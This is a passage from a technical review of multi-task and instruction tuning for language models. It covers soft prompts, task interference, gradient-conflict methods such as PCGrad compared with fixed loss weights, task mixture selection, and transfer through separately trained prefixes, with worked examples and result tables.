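| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The last two columns use the same total number of examples. Spreading them over more tasks raised the smallest model's score by 4.8 points and the largest model's by 0.7. The largest model's lead over the smallest fell from 14.3 points with 100 tasks to 2.1 with 800. Xu and colleagues conclude that adding tasks can provide much of the benefit of a larger model.

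Wang and colleagues dispute this, because their scores kept rising with model size even with 757 training tasks. The choice of test tasks may explain the disagreement. Many of the company's tasks are yes/no questions about sales conversations, so a collection of 800 probably includes some that closely resemble each test task. When Xu and colleagues added company tasks, the average score on public datasets did not rise steadily, and they accept that their conclusion holds only when training and test tasks are similar.

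### Soft prompts inside multi-task training

ZeroPrompt also gives each training task its own soft prompt, followed by a list of the possible answers and a description of the task. Training changes both the soft prompts and the model's weights, so the model is not frozen. In an ablation on unseen tasks, the soft prompts made a large difference only for types of task absent from training, such as extracting keywords. On these, the model averaged 41.6 with soft prompts and 35.7 without them. On new tasks of types seen in training, the difference was 0.4 points.

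An unseen task has no soft prompt of its own, so Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to judge which training tasks had the most similar inputs. They then compared several ways to fill the empty place. The table gives averages for the types of task that were absent from training:

| Soft prompt for the unseen task | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| Average of the trained prompts, weighted by similarity | 40.7 |
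| Prompt of the most similar training task | 41.0 |
| Random vectors | 41.6 |

Random vectors contain no information about any task, yet they did at least as well as the trained prompts. The differences between the last three rows are too small to rank them. But if the trained prompts had contained much information useful for new types of task, they should have clearly beaten random vectors.

The soft prompts therefore probably helped by changing how the weights were trained. Xu and colleagues intended them to separate task-specific knowledge from general knowledge. If each prompt captured the details of its own task, the shared weights could learn more of what the tasks have in common. The model still did better on new types of task with some vectors in the prompt's position than with none, perhaps because it had always been trained with them. On familiar types, all four options scored between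 46.7 and 46.8.

Xu and colleagues suggest that choosing a prompt is hard because tasks with similar inputs can require different answers. For example, a model might be given a film review to judge its sentiment or to summarize it. RoSPr also retrieves prompts by input similarity, and its gain on T0 was small too, at two points.

### Instructions, answer formats or shared skills?

Instruction tuning could help with a new task because the model learns to follow instructions, learns what answers should look like, or practises skills that the new task also needs. Webson and colleagues take no position on why written prompts help.

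Wei and colleagues tested the role of instructions by training LaMDA-PT on the same datasets without them. One version was trained on only inputs and outputs, and the training data for another also included the name of the task and dataset. The table gives averages over four held-out clusters. The untuned model's figure was calculated in the same way from its scores on the individual datasets.

| Multi-task training | Input at test time | Average |
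|---|---|---|
| None | prompts written for GPT-3 | 38.5 |
| Inputs and outputs only | instructions | 37.3 |
| With task and dataset names | instructions | 46.6 |
| With task and dataset names | task and dataset names | 47.0 |
| With instructions | instructions | 55.2 |

Fine-tuning on many tasks without task names or instructions brought no gain on unseen tasks. Fine-tuning with task names brought about half the gain of fine-tuning with instructions. The comparison somewhat favours instructions, because the models trained without them were first given instructions at test time. The model trained with neither names nor instructions also had to infer which task each training input belonged to, much like the single shared prompt in *CrossPT*.

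An experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct distinguishes better between the explanations. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the model on the same tasks and answers, but each version saw the tasks described differently, with definitions, worked examples or both. They then tested each version on unseen tasks with every kind of description.

| Description in training | Tested with a definition | Tested with two examples | Tested with both |
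|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

All three versions had the same opportunity to learn answer formats and shared skills. Yet when the test supplied only a definition, the version trained on examples scored half as high as the one trained on definitions. This model therefore had to learn to use definitions during training, and practice with examples did not teach it to do so.

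Answer formats matter most when the model has to write its answer freely. The untuned T5 had to do this on Super-NaturalInstructions and scored close to simple copying, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer. T0's gains can't come from learning to write a valid answer, because its evaluation, like RoSPr's, compares only the probabilities of the listed answers.

ZeroPrompt provides the best evidence for shared skills. Xu and colleagues held out news classification and added other types of task to the training set one after another. Intent classification, which also assigns short texts to categories, raised the score from 17 to 49. Tasks that compare two sentences then lowered it by 7 points, while sentiment, summarisation and reading comprehension changed it little. Adding other news datasets last raised it from 50 to 81. For inference, sentence-pair tasks raised the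 score from 32 to 37 and intent classification raised it to 39, but nothing else helped. All these tasks came with written descriptions, so learning to follow instructions did not make up for a lack of related training tasks.

### Prompt tuning on an instruction-tuned model

Instruction tuning and soft prompts can also work together. Wei and colleagues trained soft prompts of ten vectors for the eight SuperGLUE tasks, both on LaMDA-PT and on FLAN. For each task they used a version of FLAN whose training had included no task from the same cluster. These are the average scores:

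| Examples for training the soft prompt | LaMDA-PT | FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63.8 | 78.1 |
| Full training set | 79.2 | 87.4 |

With soft prompts trained on 32 examples, FLAN came close to what LaMDA-PT achieved with the full training sets. But LaMDA-PT's low scores with 32 examples reflect the soft prompts more than the model. The soft prompts reached 55.5% on BoolQ and 52.4% on RTE, while the same model with a written prompt and no training reached 81.0% and 73.3%. Even on FLAN, the soft prompt for BoolQ scored 77.5%, slightly below the 80.2% from written instructions.

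The results with full training sets are more reliable, and in those, soft prompts scored 8.2 points higher on average on FLAN than on LaMDA-PT. The gap was largest on WiC, the word-sense task, where they scored 54.9% on LaMDA-PT, not far above guessing, and 74.0% on FLAN. On ReCoRD, the scores were almost equal, at 84.8% and 85.1%.

Training the weights on other tasks thus made a new task easier to learn with a soft prompt. This fits the evidence that a prompt depends heavily on what the frozen model can already do. It also makes the two approaches harder to compare, because multi-task fine-tuning is part of the reason a soft prompt works well on an instruction-tuned model.

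### Reinforcement learning on many tasks

Recent work often uses reinforcement learning instead of labelled answers. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough test of transfer. It introduces 400 programs, called environments, that generate problems such as sorting lists, solving Sudokus and finding integrals, and check the answers. Each environment moves to harder problems once the model solves 90% of those at the current highest level.

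Zeng and colleagues held out 50 environments at random and drew 50 problems from each. They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining environments. Training on more environments improved all four models' results on the held-out problems. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on only a few did not run out of examples. This suggests that the gain came from the variety of tasks. However, a random split can put similar environments in both the training and held-out sets, which FLAN's clusters were meant to prevent.

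Tests on outside benchmarks avoid part of this problem. Training a 1.5-billion-weight model on all 400 environments raised its average over six mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points. The model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and continuing that original training added 0.49 points with more than three times the computation. That baseline is weak because the model had stopped improving on its original data. In a fairer comparison, Zeng and colleagues started from a model without such training and used the same set-up to train it on either the 400 environments or a large set of mathematics problems. Training on the environments gave results about 2 points higher.

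Other studies vary the number of tasks less widely. *Forge* (2026) trained models on three or ten optimisation tasks, and they averaged 53.0 and 53.6 respectively on other kinds of benchmark. The ten-task version had less than a third as much data per task, but a 0.6-point difference is weak evidence that variety helps. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments, and scores rose at each step. It describes diminishing returns because the last step helped less, but that step added only 10 environments, while the previous one added 25.

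For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, how tasks combine may matter as much as how many there are. *CompoWorld* (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,000 recorded attempts at tasks that each used either a single environment or several, with the same number of environments overall. Training on the combined tasks led to scores of 33.3 on AutomationBench and 17.5 on τ³-Banking, compared with 12.8 and 9.6 for training on single environments. Single-environment training left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B slightly worse on τ³-Banking and a planning benchmark than before fine-tuning. *CrossEnv* (2026) found that agents also improved on new combinations of environments they had trained in, which is an easier test than a wholly new environment.

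Joint training on only a few tasks can also help with unseen ones. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks, trained GLM 4.5 Air with reinforcement learning on two search tasks: finding an item that meets several conditions, and writing reports from biomedical papers. The model also improved on four search tasks it wasn't trained on, including questions about financial reports and software documentation. All six tasks use the same search tool, so the model could carry over its way of searching.

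More training does not always improve transfer. In preliminary experiments with agents, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that scores on unseen environments fell during reinforcement learning while scores on the training domains rose.

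## Why does joint training make some tasks worse, and can it be balanced?

Training on many tasks can help a model with new ones but make it worse at some of the tasks it trained on. T5-base, for example, got worse at judging grammar when it trained on all the GLUE tasks together. This interference has three main causes. Two tasks may need opposite changes to the same weights (conflicting gradients), which methods that adjust the gradients address. One task may have much more data or much larger losses than another, which sampling rates and loss weights can correct. The model may also be too small to learn all the tasks, in which case a larger model can help. These causes often occur together, so it is hard to know which remedy a mixture of tasks needs.

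### Conflicting gradients

The gradient of a task's loss measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, with step size η. If the step goes against another vector g instead, the loss of a task with gradient gᵢ changes by about −η·(gᵢ·g). This is a first-order estimate, which ignores curvature.

Take a model with two weights and two tasks, whose gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 1). Ordinary joint training adds them, so g = (−2, 1), and the losses change as follows:

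first task: −η·(1·(−2) + 0·1) = +2η

second task: −η·((−3)·(−2) + 1·1) = −7η

The total loss falls by 5η, but the first task gets worse because the second task's gradient points almost the opposite way and is more than three times as long, so it dominates the sum.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, propose a correction called PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients). Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, as it is here (−3). PCGrad then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

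g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂/|g₂|²)·g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.3·(−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂·g₁/|g₁|²)·g₁ = (−3, 1) + 3·(1, 0) = (0, 1)

The sum is now (0.1, 1.3). A step against it lowers the first loss by 0.1η and the second by 1.0η, so both tasks improve, but the total falls by only 1.1η instead of 5η. For small steps, following the plain sum always reduces the total fastest, so protecting the first task slows that reduction.

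PCGrad changes only gradients that conflict. If two gradients are exactly opposite, such as (1, 0) and (−3, 0), both projections are zero and training stops, even though the total loss could still fall. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are noisy. With three or more tasks, removing one conflict can create another, so PCGrad goes through the other tasks in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced the rival method CAGrad, notes that PCGrad needs this random order to work well, and suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may therefore not always be right.

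Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause harm when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the loss surface is strongly curved. Conflict alone is not harmful, they argue, because adding the gradients is still the correct way to reduce the total loss. Under those conditions, a long step improves the dominant task less than the gradient predicts and harms the other task more. They prove that one PCGrad step then leaves the total loss no higher than an ordinary step does, if the step is large enough. The step-size requirement weakens this result considerably, because on a quadratic loss the step must be so large that an ordinary update would not lower the total loss at all. A smaller learning rate would also solve that problem, so the case for PCGrad depends mainly on experiments.

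### Unequal data and unequal losses

Suppose a mixture has seven tasks with between 40,000 and 540,000 examples each, 1.609 million in total. If the developer samples in proportion to dataset size, the smallest task supplies 2.5% of the examples, so a batch of 32 contains about 0.8 examples of that task on average.

Developers often adjust each task's share of the training data with a temperature T, sampling from each task in proportion to its size raised to the power 1/T. T = 1 keeps the original proportions, T = 2 uses the square root of size, and very high values approach equal shares. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) tested this on translation, where some languages have far more data than others.

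| Examples in the task | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540,000 | 33.6% | 24.0% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
| 393,000 | 24.4% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 14.3% |
| 364,000 | 22.6% | 19.7% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| 105,000 | 6.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 101,000 | 6.3% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| 66,000 | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| 40,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 10.7% | 14.3% |

A task with a small share of the training examples has little influence on the weights, and the model may underfit it, learning less than the examples could teach. Giving a small dataset a large share means repeating its examples. In a run of 1.609 million examples, square-root sampling goes through the smallest dataset 2.6 times and covers about 70% of the largest, while equal shares go through the smallest 5.7 times and cover only 43% of the largest. After enough repetition, the model starts to overfit, memorising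 the small dataset and getting worse on new examples of the same task.

Tasks also differ in how fast a model learns them, so even with well-chosen shares, the model can overfit one task while still underfitting another. *mSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by removing datasets during training. It trains on the full mixture, finds the dataset that starts to overfit first, returns to the checkpoint where the model did best on that dataset, and continues without it. It then repeats the process with the remaining datasets. The method consistently beat four baselines across 10 benchmarks and six base models.

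The scale of a task's loss has much the same effect as the amount of data it has. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies its gradient by ten. On average over many batches, doubling a task's loss weight is equivalent to sampling it twice as often relative to the others. In language models, the scale can depend, for example, on whether the loss is summed or averaged over the tokens of an answer.

In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to draw coloured grids and to answer questions about them. When they scaled down the drawing task's gradient to compensate for a drawing having 26 output tokens and an answer only one, average drawing accuracy fell from 99.8% to 60.7%, because some runs never learned to draw. The scaling did not help question answering either, which scored 62.2% instead of 63.0%.

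### Limited capacity

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) show how model size interacts with each task's share of the training data. They analyse a simple linear model that learns several tasks through a shared layer with room for N features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces that task's loss. The best shared layer keeps the N features with the highest utility.

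Suppose a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, and each has three useful features, which reduce its loss by 1, 0.25 and 0.11. Multiplying these reductions by each task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for the common task's features and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the rare task's. A model with room for two features learns two from the common task and none from the rare one, although it could learn either task well by itself. A model with room for three also learns the rare task's main feature. The smaller model can learn that feature too if the rare task's share rises to 30%, because the two highest utilities are then 0.70 and 0.30, one from each task.

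Huang and colleagues also pretrained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text, adding two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. In another experiment, they inserted N examples of a task every N batches, so that changing N changed the gaps between appearances but not the task's overall frequency. Models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer. They propose that a small model partly learns the rare task each time it appears, then loses this progress while training on other text, whereas a larger model retains enough to build on.

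Limited capacity and conflicting gradients are therefore partly the same problem. In a small model, more tasks depend on the same weights, so an update for one task is more likely to interfere with another. But these experiments concern pretraining. A large pretrained model already has many of the features that fine-tuning tasks need, so capacity may matter less during fine-tuning.

### Measuring interference

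Showing that joint training made a task worse requires comparing two models of the same size with the same data for that task, one trained on it alone and the other trained on additional tasks as well. A low score after joint training is not enough, because the task may simply be hard. If both models train for the same number of steps, the jointly trained one gets fewer updates on the task being compared. Giving it as many updates on that task as the other model takes more compute.

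Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, chose the first option. Every model could train for up to 100,000 steps with batches of the same size. They define interference as

I = (loss after single-task training − loss after joint training) / loss after single-task training

A negative I means joint training did harm. If the loss is 2.0 after training on one language pair and 2.1 after joint training, I = −0.05, a 5% higher loss.

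One experiment trained models to translate English into Spanish, using 15 million sentence pairs, and into other languages, using another 60 million. Joint training made the Spanish translations much worse in models with 11 and 44 million weights. The harm disappeared at 176 million, and at about 700 million joint training clearly improved the Spanish translations. With 3.8 million Spanish examples and 32 times as much data in other languages, the largest model's loss was over 10% lower than after training on Spanish alone. Similarity between languages made little difference once the language of interest had plenty of data, and Chinese interfered with Spanish about as much as French did.

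The temperature also mattered. Earlier work had mostly used T = 5, following *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, but Shaham and colleagues found that T = 1 or 2 was often better in their two larger models, both for languages with little data and for those with a lot. They suggest that badly chosen temperatures explain some earlier reports of severe interference. Their translation models were trained from random weights, so the results may not carry over exactly to fine-tuned language models. However, the design separates interference from task difficulty more clearly than most later studies do.

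### Interference in instruction tuning

*Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health Problem, Emotion* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to detect mental health problems, emotions and sentiment in text. After joint training, the model's micro-F1 on mental health problems, the hardest task, was only 0.195 out of 1. The model scored 0.774 on sentiment but recognised no positive texts, the rarer class. Training on one task per stage always produced valid labels.

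The paper attributes the problem to the gradients of the easier tasks, but the scores can't establish this because class imbalance alone can make a model always choose the majority answer. A valid label can still be wrong, so the perfect format score does not measure how well training in stages solved the hardest task.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, studied interference much more systematically. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 110 papers on motor control into eight types of exercise, such as definitions, multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and critiques of a study's methods. They then trained LoRA corrections of rank 16 on different combinations, always with 6,000 examples in total, and tested the models on a type that was not in the mixture. The study comprises 751 training runs on models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. These are the results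 for Qwen3-32B on two of the held-out types:

| Training data | Multi-hop questions | Critiques |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7% |
| All seven other types, equal shares | 22% | 8% |
| Selected types | 34% | 16% |

Training on all the other task types barely helped, because one harmful type cancelled most of the benefit of the rest. For multi-hop questions, that type was critiques, which lowered accuracy by 9.7 points when they took the place of an average type in the mixture. Two types also didn't always affect each other in the same way. Using definitions instead of an average type raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

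This interference doesn't fit any of the three causes well. The harm from critiques was between 9.3 and 11.6 points at all five sizes of Qwen3, which span a 53-fold range, so a shortage of weights in the underlying model is an unlikely cause. PCGrad couldn't have corrected the interference, because the training data contained no examples of the target task from which to compute a gradient. The model may instead have learned habits from one task that are wrong for another. Answer format explains at most part of the effect. When Siboni and Rostami counted only single-sentence answers, the two largest gains from selecting tasks remained, while two others vanished or reversed.

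Their scores measure how similar an answer is to one written by GPT-5-mini, and no human judges rated the answers. Dropping a task type also leaves room for more examples of the others, so the design can't fully separate the harm of a bad task from the benefit of more data on good ones.

Their analysis also limits what we can conclude from the finding that more training tasks improve results on unseen ones. If each task has its own effect, this finding shows only that the average added task helps, not that every task does or that the number of tasks matters apart from which ones they are. In their experiments on Qwen3-32B, the choice of source tasks explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on a target task, while the number of tasks explained 11%.

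Other recent studies also find both harm and benefit. *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reports that programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) found that a LoRA correction trained on one dataset could help or harm seemingly unrelated tasks. The length of the training answers influenced the model's outputs on other tasks, an effect one would not predict from how similar the tasks' subjects are.

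Joint training with reinforcement learning gives mixed results even within one domain. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several domains with one trained only on mathematics, giving each 64 attempts at every problem of the 2025 AIME. The jointly trained model did better on 16 of the 30 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. The paper reports a positive effect overall, but a split of 16 to 11 could easily arise by chance. The count is better evidence that joint training did no serious harm than that it helped.

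### Do gradient methods beat fixed weights?

The simplest remedy, called scalarisation, is to minimise a weighted sum of the losses, with weights fixed throughout training. PCGrad and similar optimisers instead recompute the balance at every step. In the example with two model weights, the PCGrad direction (0.1, 1.3) equals 4·g₁ + 1.3·g₂, so a weighted sum with loss weights of 4 and 1.3 would produce the same step. Any ratio of the first loss weight to the second between 3 and 3.33 would lower both losses. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad always amounts to such a reweighting, which varies from step to step and is partly random when there are more than two tasks.

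"In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning" compared several optimisers designed for multi-task training with simply minimising the unweighted sum of the task losses, on image recognition and simulated robot control. With standard protection against overfitting, such as early stopping, none of the optimisers consistently beat the plain sum. This held even for street scenes, where one task's loss was about ten times as large as the other's. In robot control, Yu and colleagues had reported an advantage of more than 30 percentage points for PCGrad, one of these optimisers, but the plain sum matched PCGrad on ten tasks when combined with better reward scaling and other standard techniques.

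The special optimisers also need more computation. Most compute a separate gradient for every task, while training on the plain sum of the task losses needs only one. With 40 tasks on photographs of faces, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as training on the sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these methods help mainly by preventing overfitting, since they add noise to training or stop it before the total loss reaches its minimum. Without explicit protection against overfitting, training on the sum reached similar accuracy if it stopped earlier.

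Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested the idea on translation, which is closer to language-model training. They trained one model to translate from English into both French and Chinese, varying the share of French from 10% to 90%. The results form a trade-off curve, along which improving one language makes the other worse. PCGrad and four other methods all landed on this curve, so a suitable fixed share could match each of them. The task weights these methods assigned barely changed during most training runs.

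Translation from English to French and Romanian gave a different result because Romanian had only 610,000 examples, about 1.5% of the total. The training losses formed a trade-off curve, but the test losses did not. Both languages did best when Romanian had a share of about 30%. The special optimisers set nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on new text. Equal weights repeat the small dataset many more times, so the optimisers balanced the training losses without accounting for the risk of overfitting.

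Xin and colleagues also found that the extra compute was better used on a larger model. Calculating separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 to 5 steps per second. A plain model with four times as many layers ran at a similar speed and moved the whole trade-off curve, so that both languages could improve. Some advantages in earlier papers may come from poor tuning of the baselines. When only three learning rates were tried, the choice of those three caused six to seven times as much variation as the random seed.

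### Trade-offs that fixed weights can miss

In theory, minimizing a weighted average of task losses with fixed weights can miss good compromises. Suppose training could produce three models, A, B and C, whose losses on two tasks are (1, 5), (5, 1) and (3.5, 3.5). None of them is better than another on both tasks, and a developer might prefer C for its balance. But C's weighted average loss is 3.5 whatever the weights, while either A or B always has an average of 3 or less, so no choice of weights selects C.

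Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that fixed task weights can miss some of the best trade-offs between tasks in linear networks whose shared layer is too small. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best result at once, and any positive weights will find that solution. With a single shared unit, fixed weights can in general reach every best trade-off only under a strict condition: flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions must be able to remove every negative correlation between tasks. Three tasks that are all negatively correlated with each other fail this condition, because flipping one task's sign makes two of the correlations positive but leaves the third negative.

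One experiment used a single shared unit to predict forces in three robot arms. Across 100,000 random choices of weights, most solutions favoured one or two tasks, and none fell within a large region of balanced solutions. MGDA, an optimiser that looks for a step that improves all tasks, found solutions in this region.

Randomisation can also fill the gap. A system that chooses randomly between A and B for each answer, with equal probability, has an average loss of 3 on each task, which is better than C. But anyone who stores both models could use each for the task it does well and get a loss of 1 on each task, so randomisation is mainly of theoretical interest.

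This proof does not contradict the 2022 experiments, because it covers only linear networks with either one shared unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks, and all tasks must share the same inputs. Hu and colleagues say they are not disputing the findings of Xin and colleagues, and that a theory of why fixed weights work so well in modern networks is still missing. Their result is most relevant when capacity is scarce, where the experiments of Shaham and colleagues suggest that a larger model removes much of the conflict.

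### What later experiments found

The debate has since moved towards how to find good weights efficiently. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that fixed weights can miss some trade-offs in theory, but notes that in many large experiments they did as well as the special optimisers or better. Searching for the best weights still takes several training runs. As a middle way, *SIMS* (2026) combines the losses with a non-linear formula, which is meant to reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses without using memory to store a gradient for every task.

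Jiang and colleagues directly tested the assumption behind PCGrad that less conflict leads to a better model. They trained their small transformer 63 times with different optimisers, data shares and random seeds. The table gives average accuracy for four of the methods.

| Method | Answering questions | Drawing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 63.0% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| PCGrad | 64.1% | 99.9% | 82.0% |
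| CAGrad | 63.6% | 99.9% | 81.8% |
| MGDA | 38.9% | 100% | 69.4% |

The amount of conflict early in training had a rank correlation of only −0.20 with the final mean score, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. Conflict in one layer was a somewhat better predictor, at −0.36. In a separate experiment, removing more and more of the conflict while keeping everything else the same did not improve the results. MGDA did worst of the four, although it had found the balanced solutions in the robot experiment. It gives more weight to tasks with small gradients, and here the drawing task, which was already nearly perfect, had much smaller gradients. The network was small enough to train on a laptop, so these results don't rule out a benefit in large models.

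Gradient surgery has improved results in some experiments on language models. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained two models on mathematics, chat and instruction following, and applied the projection separately to each part of the network. On one model, the overall average was 45.0, compared with 44.6 for ordinary mixing and 43.0 for a single projection over the whole network. On the other, it was 32.6, compared with 27.3 for ordinary mixing and 30.3 for the single projection. The gain over ordinary mixing on this second model is substantial, especially on chat, where the score rose from 22.9 to 30.5. But the comparison doesn't show whether mixing the three tasks in better proportions would have done as well.

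LoRA makes these methods more practical by shrinking the gradients they store and project. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) applies PCGrad's projection only to the two small LoRA matrices, which at rank 8 have less than 0.1% as many parameters as the full model. Storing and projecting the gradients then takes almost no extra memory or computation. The time to compute them still grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, because each task needs its own backward pass through the frozen model.

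### Choosing and grouping the tasks

Adjusting the mixture before training avoids computing separate gradients for each task, but simple rules for choosing the mixture give inconsistent results. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 25,000 examples, varying the share from each task. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, equal shares scored 35.0% and shares in proportion to dataset size scored 35.9%. Proportional shares also did better on MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, but slightly worse on following instructions. A mixture based on estimated relationships between tasks beat both on BBH at every training-set size, by up to 7 points, and reached 42.0% with 100,000 examples.

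*ADAPT* (2025) instead learns each task's share of the training data during training. It trains three models of about a billion weights or less on 20 types of task, and describes its results on 11 other benchmarks as competitive with those from equal and proportional shares at the same token budget. This suggests that the standard mixtures are hard to beat by much on average performance.

Selecting tasks seems to help more when the developer cares about one target. Siboni and Rostami estimate the effect of each source task from a set of short training runs, then keep only those that help the target. These are the selected mixtures that scored 34% on multi-hop questions and 16% on critiques. Choosing the sources most similar to the target did worse on both, because a similar task can still be harmful. In a check on Qwen3-32B, 24 training runs, or about 22 hours on one GPU, gave 96% of the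 benefit of the full set of runs. Selections made with the largest model also beat equal shares in 11 of 12 tests on smaller ones. However, accuracy on the other task types was on average 2.4 points lower than with the full mixture.

A developer who wants to keep all the tasks can train on them in separate groups. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates how strongly datasets conflict at the start of training and divides them into groups with little internal conflict. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on each group and merges the copies into one set of weights. The copies don't need to communicate during training, so they are easy to train on separate machines. But the method only postpones some of the conflict, because the merged model still has to handle every group's tasks with the same weights.

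## Do separately trained prefixes transfer better than joint fine-tuning?

A developer can also train a separate prefix for each source task on a frozen model, instead of dividing the tasks into groups. No task's gradient then changes another task's parameters, and the tasks interact only when someone combines the prefixes. *Learning Easily Updated General Purpose Text Representations with Adaptable Task-Specific Prefixes* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of this approach with multi-task fine-tuning. Both methods used the same seven source tasks, and prefixes did slightly better on eight unseen tasks.

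### Seven prefixes and one fine-tuned model

A social network may want to know a post's topic, its sentiment and whether it is offensive. Running a separate fine-tuned model for each question is slow. Running one model once and feeding its output vectors to several small classifiers takes less compute. The experiment therefore tests transfer through fixed text representations.

The source tasks are MNLI and QNLI (inference), QQP (duplicate questions), SST-2 and Yelp-2 (sentiment), ReCoRD (reading comprehension) and WinoGrande (common sense). The method has four steps:

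1. For each source task, train a prefix of five positions on a frozen RoBERTa-large, independently of the other tasks.
2. Join the seven prefixes end to end, which adds 35 keys and 35 values to every layer.
3. Run the target task's texts through the frozen model with the joined prefix in place, and keep the output vectors.
4. Train one attention layer and a small classifier on these vectors, and leave everything else fixed.

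The seven prefixes together have 1.7 million parameters, about 0.5% of the model's size. Huang and colleagues followed P-Tuning v2 but left out the position encoding that its code adds to prefixes, because joining the prefixes would move most of them away from the positions they had in training.

The joint baseline is a RoBERTa-large model with all its weights fine-tuned on the seven source tasks and then frozen, with the same kind of classifier trained on it. The table also includes a frozen RoBERTa-large without any source training and a separate, fully fine-tuned model for each target. Scores are averages of five runs.

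| Target task | No source training | Joint fine-tuning | Joined prefixes | Full fine-tuning on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 58.59 | 82.16 | 84.86 | 86.38 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 77.28 | 84.90 | 85.37 | 88.01 |
| CR (sentiment) | 91.66 | 91.03 | 92.03 | 93.59 |
| MR (sentiment) | 87.99 | 90.60 | 90.08 | 91.19 |
| MPQA (sentiment) | 90.29 | 90.83 | 91.05 | 91.93 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 70.53 | 79.44 | 80.84 | 85.28 |
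| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 68.74 | 74.00 | 75.66 | 80.80 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 57.27 | 66.53 | 70.90 | 77.77 |
| Average | 75.29 | 82.44 | 83.85 | 86.87 |

The gap between no source training and full fine-tuning was 11.58 points. Prefixes closed about 74% of it and joint fine-tuning about 62%. Most of the benefit came from training on source tasks at all, and using prefixes instead of joint fine-tuning added 1.4 points.

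CosmosQA alone accounts for 39% of that lead, and without CosmosQA the average lead is 1.0 point. Joint fine-tuning did better on MR by 0.5 points. Huang and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied. They tested RTE on two thirds of the 277 development examples, so the 2.7-point lead there amounts to about five questions.

Every target task also has at least one source task of the same type. For instance, RTE resembles MNLI, and both MR and SST-2 consist of sentences from film reviews. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about transfer to targets that resemble none of the source tasks.

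### Do easy tasks dominate joint training?

Huang and colleagues suggest that inference and common-sense tasks are harder than the others, and that simpler tasks such as sentiment analysis may dominate joint training. They did not test this explanation.

The results fit it, but a method that was slightly better at everything would produce much the same pattern. Prefixes lead by 4.4 points on common sense and 2.7 on inference, but by an average of only 0.2 on the three sentiment tasks, which left little room for any difference. Even without source training, the frozen model was within 3.2 points of full fine-tuning on all three, compared with a gap of 20.5 points on CosmosQA.

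Two other results count against the explanation. Joint fine-tuning closed 85% of the gap on RTE, more than on any other target, so the model evidently retained a lot of what it learned about inference. In a later experiment, removing the SST-2 prefix improved performance on inference and commonsense targets, even though that prefix had been trained separately from the other tasks. A sentiment task can therefore hurt performance when prefixes are combined, without dominating the training of other tasks.

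A direct test would be to retrain the joint model without the sentiment tasks, or with a larger share of commonsense examples. The joint model's scores on its source tasks would also help, since it should score low on any task that others dominated during training.

### Removing and adding source tasks

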